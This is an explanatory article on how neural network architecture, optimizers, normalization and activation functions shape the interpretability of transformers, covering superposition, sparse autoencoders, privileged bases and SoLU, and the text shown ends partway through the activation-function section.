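# How neural network architecture affects interpretability

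## What interpretability tools assume about a network

A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, the operation each layer performs, and how the layers connect. Designers fix the architecture before training, which then sets the weights, the numbers inside those operations. A large language model has billions of weights. Interpretability is the effort to work out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the network's internal computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns by designing the training procedure, but do not specify what it learns.

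Architecture matters to interpretability because every interpretability tool relies on assumptions about the network parts it analyzes. Researchers built most current tools for the transformer, and Barez and colleagues list transferring them to other architectures among the field's open problems.

### The transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for this job, the computation at each position can draw on that position and earlier ones but never on later ones. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP. With x for the vector at one position, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders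 Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer in two steps:

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each sublayer adds its output to the stream rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

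Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three short vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The weights make up the head's attention pattern. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of the wider vector are the neurons.

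A normalization step rescales the stream before it enters each sublayer, keeping its overall size roughly constant. This makes the input to each sublayer depend on everything in the stream at once, so tools that add up separate contributions have to account for the rescaling.

### Features and superposition

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its variables. You can't understand a line of code without knowing what its variables stand for. Researchers hope the network's variables will turn out to be features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".

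Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They use the third, which they concede is slightly circular. In practice, researchers model a feature as a direction in activation space, so an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input.

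A network is easier to interpret when each neuron represents one feature. Some neurons do, and are called monosemantic, but many are polysemantic and respond to several. One neuron in a vision model, for example, responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample: if two perpendicular features in a two-neuron layer are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Whether features have any reason to line up with neurons depends on whether the layer has a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture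 or training treats as special.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to draw. The input x is a list of feature strengths. A matrix W compresses x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and the model reconstructs the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset, or bias, for each feature. Training minimizes the squared error, with more important features weighted more heavily. The model had five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense (nearly always active), it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

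The pentagon has five feature directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 produces a readout along another feature's direction equal to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and the last four are interference. ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two false positives but also lowers the readout for feature 1 to 0.69.

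Suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. Their directions partly cancel, and the sum is a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. No decoder could distinguish this input from one in which only feature 2 is active, at strength 0.62.

Sparsity makes the trade worthwhile because these collisions happen only when two features are active at once. If the five features switch on independently, the odds are as follows.

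| Chance that each feature is active | No feature active | Exactly one active | Two or more active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 15.6% | 81.3% |
| 10% | 59.0% | 32.8% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Between the second row and the third, each feature becomes ten times rarer, but collisions become about eighty times rarer. Shi and colleagues work out a simpler case exactly. Two on-off features, each active with probability p, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Storing only one feature gives an average squared error of p. Storing both gives 2p², because decoding errors occur only when both are active. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

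The toy model needs its nonlinearity to benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions. In a purely linear version, the loss rewards representing each feature and penalizes every overlap, and Elhage and colleagues show that storing the extra features then never lowers the loss. With ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active at a time.

Real networks have room for far more features than the pentagon does, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But the toy model paper calls it "very unclear" how far its results carry over to real networks. The evidence from trained language models is suggestive but incomplete. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found early-layer neurons that each responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word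 sequences. A sum of three such neurons picked out the compound almost perfectly. This is what superposition would look like, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the features outnumber the neurons.

### How the tools work

The simplest tool is a probe, a small model, usually linear, that predicts a label from an activation. Researchers fit it to activations from inputs with known labels, such as French and non-French text. Linear probing assumes that the feature lies along a direction. When that assumption fails, the probe can score low even though the activation contains the information. In the one-dimensional example above, the best linear readout captures half of each feature's variance however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. A high score doesn't show that the network has learned the feature, because many properties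 are linearly readable even from a randomly initialized network. A probe can therefore show that information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a label chosen in advance. It maps an activation x to a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of z. Researchers call these entries latents to distinguish them from the features they are supposed to match. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction and the second term penalizes activity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained typical SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, with 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the residual stream. The method assumes that features are sparse, that each is a single straight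 direction, and that each is visible at the layer under study. An SAE fits only one site in one model, so each new architecture needs a new set, and training a set can take a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues report that Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. This lets researchers trace connections between features without going through thousands of individual neurons. In Dunefsky and colleagues' method, a feature of strength z in an early transcoder contributes z × (d · e) to a feature in a later one, where d is the direction that the early feature writes and e is the direction that the later feature reads. The product d · e depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. They used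 the same calculation, without running the model on text, to find that a feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small connects most strongly to tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames. The method relies on layers adding to a shared stream, so that later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. It also assumes that each layer applies one fixed function to every token, which is not true of a layer that routes tokens to different small networks.

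Ablation tests whether a component matters by removing it. The researcher overwrites its activation with zeros, with its average, or with a value from an unrelated input, and measures how much worse the model performs. Gurnee and colleagues did this to neurons that detect French text. Removing one raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by 8% in a model of 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one of 6.9 billion. The choice of replacement changes the result, so scores from zero-ablation and mean-ablation are not comparable. Ablation also assumes that the same component runs on every token. If a component is active on only some tokens, an average over a whole dataset combines its effect on those tokens with results from tokens where it did not run.

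Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output shifts towards the first. Engels and colleagues, whose study Shi and colleagues review, found that some models represent the days of the week and the months as circles in a plane. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching that plane alone reproduced most of the effect of patching the entire layer. The two runs must have corresponding parts in the same positions, and the conclusion covers only the inputs tried. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that a patch may show that a Polish-surname feature drives a later feature on one sentence, but not whether English surnames would do the same on another.

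Attribution graphs combine several of these ideas. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues (2025), researchers replace all the MLPs with transcoders, run one prompt, and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from that run. Contributions between active features are then additive, and the researchers can draw them as a network from input tokens to output. Error nodes hold whatever the transcoders fail to capture, so the graph reproduces the original model exactly on that prompt, even if parts of the computation remain unexplained. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence between input and output passed through error nodes. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

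These graphs use attention weights as a record of where information moved, but they don't explain why a head attended where it did. Researchers have argued since 2019 over how much attention weights explain, and a model that stores earlier context in a recurrent state has no such weights to freeze. Superposition is again an obstacle when moving from one prompt to a general account of the model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes connections that appear in the weights only because feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues note that, for one feature in a small language model, genuine and spurious connections overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

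### How researchers measure interpretability

To claim that one architecture is more interpretable than another, a researcher needs a measure of interpretability. The oldest is a quick human rating: a person looks at the passages that activate a neuron most and judges whether they share a pattern. Elhage and colleagues ran such ratings blind and in random order for *Softmax Linear Units*, and they warned that a design can make some neurons clearer while hiding other features where raters don't look. A worse problem is that people also find patterns for random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected top-activating sentences from BERT, an older language model, and annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for real coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or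 coordinate has a special role in the network.

Another approach, k-sparse probing, limits a probe to k neurons and tests how small k can be before accuracy falls. A search of this kind found the French-text neurons. A low k suggests that the network stores the concept in few neurons, but the network may not rely on them, as the 0.2% ablation effect in the larger model illustrates. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that a probe on an untrained chess model scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights, which correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript.

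Automated descriptions extend human rating to more latents. A language model writes a short description of a latent from examples, and the score is how well that description predicts the latent's activity on new text. This catches descriptions that fit only the original examples, but it cannot show that the network uses the thing described. The score is also noisy. In a benchmark audit that Shi and colleagues discuss, its signal-to-noise ratio was 1.8, which is too low to choose reliably between SAEs when each has been trained only once.

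Circuit size is the number of parts needed to reproduce a behaviour. Using it to measure interpretability assumes that smaller circuits are easier to understand. Marks and colleagues (2025) explained most of a small model's subject-verb agreement with about 100 SAE latents, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons explained half. This comparison somewhat overstates the latents' advantage, since one latent can combine very many neurons. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller still and scored only 0.21 for faithfulness (the share of the behaviour that the circuit retains). Removing the error terms, the part of the activations that the latents don't capture, from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so a circuit may be small because it leaves out much of the computation.

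### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Asking whether a tool still works on a new architecture assumes that it worked on the old one, and researchers now dispute this for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. The important result is that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another and real ones surely are not.

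Real activations come with no list of true features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones, whose directions or activation patterns stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing of latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. The other parts of the restricted SAEs still learned from the data. Even so, an SAE fitted to a new architecture could match the usual transformer scores without finding the network's own features.

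Some of the trouble comes from the training objective. A latent for "words beginning with S" can fail to activate on the word "short", because using one latent for both "short" and its first letter incurs a lower activity penalty than using two. Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B and called it absorption. Absorption can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a version with two perpendicular features in which the reconstruction is perfect but the latent is still missing.

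SAEs also vary from one training run to the next. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is trained from a different random seed. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents in a much smaller dictionary of 3,072, so the instability seems to depend heavily on dictionary size and on what counts as a match. SAEs have also done poorly in practical comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE latents did worse on average than plain logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels noisy. Wu and colleagues found that simple prompting steered a model's behaviour better than SAEs did, and a Google DeepMind team reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-relevant probing task.

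SAEs still capture some of what a network has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on a chess-playing transformer, where the true state of the board is known. The latents scored 0.48 for coverage of board properties, compared with 0.11 when the transformer itself was untrained. Linear probes scored 0.98. Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents could predictably change GPT-2 small's answer on a task where it must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

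## Privileged bases in the residual stream

The simplest way to interpret the residual stream, working out what each coordinate stands for, can succeed only if individual coordinates have some special role. The transformer architecture gives them almost none, yet trained models have a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. The main cause seems to be the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

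### The rotation argument

Suppose that a layer reads the residual stream x through a matrix W_in, computes a result h, and writes it back through a matrix W_out. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose Rᵀ reverses the rotation. Now replace x with Rx, W_in with W_in Rᵀ, and W_out with R W_out. The layer still computes the same h, because

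(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x

After the layer writes, the stream is

Rx + R W_out h = R(x + W_out h)

which is the old stream, rotated. Making the same change in every layer, in the initial token vectors and in the final matrix produces a model with identical outputs and completely different coordinates. Attention doesn't interfere, since heads compare queries with keys only after the reading matrices have undone the rotation.

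Nothing in the architecture therefore makes a feature line up with any one coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) expected a large feature to spread across all d coordinates, contributing roughly 1/√d of its size to each.

Rotating the activations inside an MLP changes what the network computes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). MLP neurons therefore have a privileged basis by design.

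### Outlier coordinates and the kurtosis test

Trained transformers don't behave as the rotation argument suggests. Tim Dettmers found that certain residual coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that these outliers appear early in pretraining and are especially common in the residual stream. Large features are unsurprising, but it is unclear why they lie on single coordinates when almost any other direction would serve the network equally well.

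Elhage, Lasenby and Olah wanted a test for this that did not depend on an arbitrary threshold for "large". They chose kurtosis, which measures how heavily a set of numbers is weighted towards extreme values. For the coordinates xᵢ of one activation vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution have a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis".

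Kurtosis is linked to rotation through a standard method of picking a random direction, in which each coordinate is drawn independently from the same Gaussian and the vector is then rescaled. If each feature points in a random direction, an activation vector is a weighted sum of such vectors. A sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be close to 3.

At the other extreme, a vector of 1,280 coordinates in which only one is non-zero has a kurtosis of about 1,278, the highest value possible at that width. For d coordinates, the maximum is d − 2 + 1/(d − 1). A random rotation would spread the single entry over all the coordinates, each typically about 1/36 of its size, and lower the kurtosis to about 3. A vector with 1,279 Gaussian coordinates and one that is 20 times their standard deviation has a kurtosis of about 74. Because the maximum rises with the width of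 the stream, kurtosis values from models of different widths are not directly comparable.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the coordinates are special, but a value of 3 doesn't rule this out, since the features could have Gaussian strengths. The few largest coordinates also mostly determine kurtosis, so it reveals little about the hundreds of ordinary ones.

### Ruling out causes

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter transformer whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers, or roughly 2 to 5% of the stream, and the number grew with depth. The activations' kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation.

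The researchers first tested whether normalization caused the heavy-tailed activations. LayerNorm, which many transformers use, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. The mean and the separate scales depend on the choice of coordinates. The researchers replaced LayerNorm with a form of RMSNorm that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, and uses one scale for the whole vector. This operation is the same in any rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm was not the cause.

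A second hypothesis was that the privileged basis came from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses accuracy, so it might be useful to keep large features on their own coordinates. With the rotation-invariant RMSNorm in place, the researchers could test whether the trained model depended on its coordinates by rotating all its weights. The loss rose only slightly on average, by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds, so the trained model didn't need its original coordinates.

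Precision might still matter during training, so two more models were trained with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing. This separated the basis in which layers compute from the basis in which the stream carries information between them. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write used a different rotation. Both models performed essentially as well as the original, and kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

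The shared-rotation model still had outliers, but they were now in the basis in which its layers computed, where the tails were about as heavy as in the original model. With independent rotations, only small tails remained, mostly in early layers. It seems that a single layer favours particular coordinates only weakly, and that strong outliers emerge when all the layers favour the same ones.

This pattern suggested that Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, was the cause, because Adam works in the basis in which the computer stores the weights. The researchers drew this conclusion only provisionally, since they had reached it by elimination and had not trained a model without Adam.

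### Changing the optimizer

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, so rotating the weights rotates the gradient and the step with them. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each gradient component. A gradient of (1, 0) produces a step of (1, 0), multiplied by the learning rate. The same gradient rotated by 45 degrees is (0.71, 0.71) and produces a step of (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Adam therefore treats directions along the coordinate axes differently from directions between them.

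*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2025) trained GPT-2 models with several optimizers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which like Adam rescales each weight's update separately, and about 3 with SGD. Removing bias terms or using a single-scale RMSNorm did not eliminate the outliers.

The SGD model was also the least accurate, so outliers may come with better performance. A smaller experiment controlled for this by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories to the same loss with each optimizer. SGD with momentum needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam. Excess kurtosis passed 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under SGD.

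Kaul and colleagues then designed OrthoAdam, which applies a random orthogonal matrix to the gradients and keeps Adam's running averages in the rotated basis. The optimizer still favours certain directions, but they no longer match the model's coordinates. The researchers combined OrthoAdam with softmax-1, a change to attention that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one. Softmax-1 stops heads from putting unneeded attention on the first token, but it did not remove the outliers by itself. Together the two changes reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without harming performance.

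Most of the interest in this work comes from quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 levels. If outliers stretch the range to between −20 and 20, the levels are about 2.7 apart, and most values of ordinary size round to the same one or two levels. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to remove outlier coordinates, whatever the effect on interpretability.

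Many developers are replacing Adam with Muon, which may accidentally remove some privileged bases from the residual stream. Muon takes a running average of the gradient for a whole weight matrix, writes it as UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and discards the singular values Σ, so that the step is proportional to UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient matrix rotates this step in the same way, so Muon, like SGD, does not favour the coordinates in which the weights are stored. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon as nearly twice as fast as Adam and lists DeepSeek and GLM-5 among the large training runs that use it.

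*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on Muon and outliers. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens with Muon, a single-scale RMSNorm, and an extra learned matrix that spreads out large values from the token embeddings. Excess kurtosis was 0.04. After aggressive 4-bit quantization, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam.

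Park and colleagues credit Muon with "eliminating privileged bases", but in their ablation, a model trained with Muon and neither of the other changes still had a very high excess kurtosis of 361, about a fifth of the Adam figure. This result is listed in the project's code repository, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025). The table converts all the results to ordinary kurtosis.

| Source | Training method | Kurtosis |
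|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues, optimizer comparison | Adam | 140 |
| | RMSProp | 70 |
| | SGD | about 3 |
| Kaul and colleagues, full method | Standard training | 1,657 |
| | OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | 3.1 |
| Park and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | Adam | 1,822 |
| | Muon alone | 364 |
| | Muon, single-scale RMSNorm and embedding projection | 3.04 |

The remaining outliers in the Muon-only model presumably come from the per-coordinate scales and the embeddings, which the other two changes target. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a single-scale RMSNorm made no difference, because those models used Adam, which was enough to produce outliers by itself. A production model that uses Muon but keeps ordinary normalization may well have weaker outliers rather than none. Muon was designed for hidden-layer matrices, so a model trained "with Muon" may still use Adam for its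 embeddings.

Switching optimizers late seems to matter much less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam during fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon spreads information more evenly across directions, as measured by the effective rank of the activations. But effective rank stays the same under any rotation, so it doesn't measure whether the coordinates are special.

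### What a privileged basis offers an interpreter

A privileged basis gives an interpreter a reason to inspect individual coordinates, but a coordinate may still have several meanings or none. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were outliers whatever text the model received, and they suspect that the optimizer produces these outliers and that they match no feature of the input. If so, the most conspicuous coordinates in the stream would be among the least informative. The human ratings of BERT described earlier are another reason for caution, since real coordinates looked no more meaningful than random directions.

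Most tools would still work if the residual stream lost its privileged basis. A linear probe's score is a dot product, which stays the same if the probe and the activation rotate together. Rotation also leaves a sparse autoencoder's objective unchanged. Methods that examine coordinates one at a time, such as ratings of top-activating text or k-sparse probing applied to the residual stream, would work less well.

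*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) makes a much stronger claim for coordinates. It argues that the sign of each residual coordinate carries content, that the magnitude carries confidence, and that an interpreter can read features directly without training an SAE. The method takes 50 example tokens for a category such as animals and finds the coordinates whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. It then scores any new token by the fraction of those signs it shares. Across 175 categories in four language models, the average AUC (the chance that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member) was between 0.975 and 0.993. On Gemma 3-4B, the sign patterns scored 0.952, compared with 0.824 for the best single SAE latent for each category and 0.958 for a trained combination of 20 latents.

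These are good results for a method that takes so little compute. They depend on training, since no category passed the detection threshold in untrained versions of two of the models. The patterns also carry some information about context. When a word had two senses, such as "train" the vehicle and "train" the verb, the category score was higher in the sentence with the matching sense in 77 to 80% of cases for three models and in 60% for the fourth.

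But individual coordinates are far from monosemantic. The best single coordinate for a category had an average AUC of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no signal such as a sign, this could mean that the coordinate is positive for 80% of animal tokens but also for 20% of all other tokens, which is about 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 248,000. The features Nalagatla found without labels used between about 600 and 2,800 coordinates each. Flipping the signs of a feature's coordinates during generation suppressed the concept, but only when more than about 200 to 500 were flipped. The coordinates involved also changed almost completely from layer to layer.

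The rotation argument predicts that an ordinary feature direction will be spread over hundreds of coordinates. Signs are also informative in any basis. If a vector has Gaussian coordinates, replacing each one with +1 or −1 according to its sign yields a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is about 0.80, however the coordinates are oriented. So it is not surprising that sign-only activations kept 60 to 93% of the models' top-five next-token accuracy. Showing that the original coordinates are special would require rotating the activations at random, repeating the procedure and getting worse results. Nalagatla's controls include random example sets, untrained models and shuffled weights, but not random rotations. Kurtosis can't settle the question either, because it barely depends on signs. Nalagatla claims only that the coordinates suffice for reading features, not that they are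 the best basis, and the evidence supports this narrower claim better.

Guda (2026) argues for a kind of privilege defined relative to the direction in the final matrix that corresponds to the token the model is about to predict. This direction changes with every prediction, unlike a fixed coordinate. Guda removed it from the activations and ranked the remaining directions by how much the activations varied along them across prompts. Continually scrambling the top-ranked directions changed the model's continuation after 1.2 tokens on average, whereas scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace took about 23 tokens to have an effect. Part of that gap may arise because a random subspace contains much less of the variation. The work also raises the question of whether "privileged" should mean that a direction is statistically unusual or that it matters to the model's behaviour. Outlier coordinates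 are clearly statistically unusual, but the rotation experiments show that models can do without them.

### Normalization and exact attribution

RMSNorm complicates attribution even when it is rotation-invariant. It rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so it is hard to divide credit for a prediction neatly among the layers that wrote to the stream.

Normalization lets a component affect an output coordinate it doesn't write to. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to a two-dimensional residual stream and another writes (0, 4), normalization divides the stream by its length, and the output is the first coordinate of the result. The stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the output is 0.6. Without the second component, the stream would be (3, 0), its length would be 3, and the output would be 1. The second component therefore lowers the output by 0.4, but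 a method that counts only what each component writes to the first coordinate would assign it no effect.

Researchers usually work around this by freezing the normalization divisor, as in attribution graphs. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured how inaccurate this can be for direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the final matrix to estimate how much it raises a token's score. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the estimates differed from the true direct effects by 49% of the average effect.

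They then removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Most of LayerNorm is linear, so neighbouring matrices can absorb it. The division by the standard deviation is not linear, so they divided by a constant instead, equal to the average standard deviation. Making this change everywhere at once ruined the models, so they replaced one normalization step at a time and fine-tuned in between. They also added a penalty that kept the size of the stream similar across token positions.

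The final models' losses on a filtered text collection were 0.03 to 0.10 higher than those of the best versions with LayerNorm, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The error in direct logit attribution fell to zero, which is mathematically guaranteed once the last normalization is linear. Researchers can therefore divide a prediction exactly among the components that wrote to the residual stream.

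Attribution patching uses gradients to quickly approximate the results of activation patching. Removing LayerNorm did not make the approximation more accurate on 480 prompts that gave GPT-2 Small the two-person task described earlier, although researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing much of the error. Other nonlinear parts of the network, such as attention and the MLPs, are probably responsible.

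The experiment also showed that the "confidence neurons" in GPT-2's last MLP depend on normalization. These neurons write strongly to the stream but affect all token scores about equally, which by itself does not change the predicted probabilities. They work by enlarging the stream, which increases the divisor and shrinks the differences between scores. A method with a frozen divisor would therefore measure almost no effect from them, but replacing their values with their averages changed the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium. In the version without LayerNorm, their effect disappeared and the model became overconfident.

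A model without LayerNorm is an imperfect stand-in for the original. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to several times the size of the others, but this growth disappeared when LayerNorm was removed. On an unfiltered text collection, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but it failed so badly on a few sequences that its average loss was 130. Baroni and colleagues worked only with GPT-2, and the larger models needed expensive tuning.

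Designers could instead train without normalization from the start. Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing normalization with the function tanh(αx), which is applied to each residual coordinate and squashes large values. This removes the shared divisor, so one component no longer rescales all the others. But tanh acts on each coordinate separately, as ReLU does on neurons, so the rotation argument would no longer hold and the architecture would give the residual stream a privileged basis.

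## Activation functions and the readability of neurons

An MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with individual neurons. In ordinary transformers, many features still don't line up this way, and researchers have long found most MLP neurons hard to interpret. In 2022, a team at the AI company Anthropic tried to strengthen this effect by changing the activation function. Later work casts doubt on how much the change achieved and on whether ordinary neurons are as hard to interpret as researchers had thought.

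### How SoLU favours single neurons

The usual activation function in large language models at the time was GeLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel defined it in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) as xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian falls below x. It behaves like a smoothed ReLU. An input of 4 stays almost 4, an input of 1 becomes 0.84, and an input of −4 becomes almost zero. A close approximation is x times sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

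In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax and called the result SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the whole vector of neuron inputs, and the asterisk means entry-by-entry multiplication. Softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by their total, which produces positive weights that sum to one. Under GeLU each neuron's output depends only on its own input, but under SoLU it also depends on the inputs to every other neuron in the layer.

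| Input | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.95, 1.95, 1.95, 1.95) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The SoLU activation function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax across the layer, which weakens features spread over several neurons. A feature on one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps 95% of its strength, while a feature of the same overall strength spread evenly over four neurons, as in (2, 2, 2, 2), keeps a quarter. In (4, 1, 4, 1), the two large entries reduce each other by about half and nearly erase the small ones. A network that stores features in superposition across many neurons therefore loses most of their signal.

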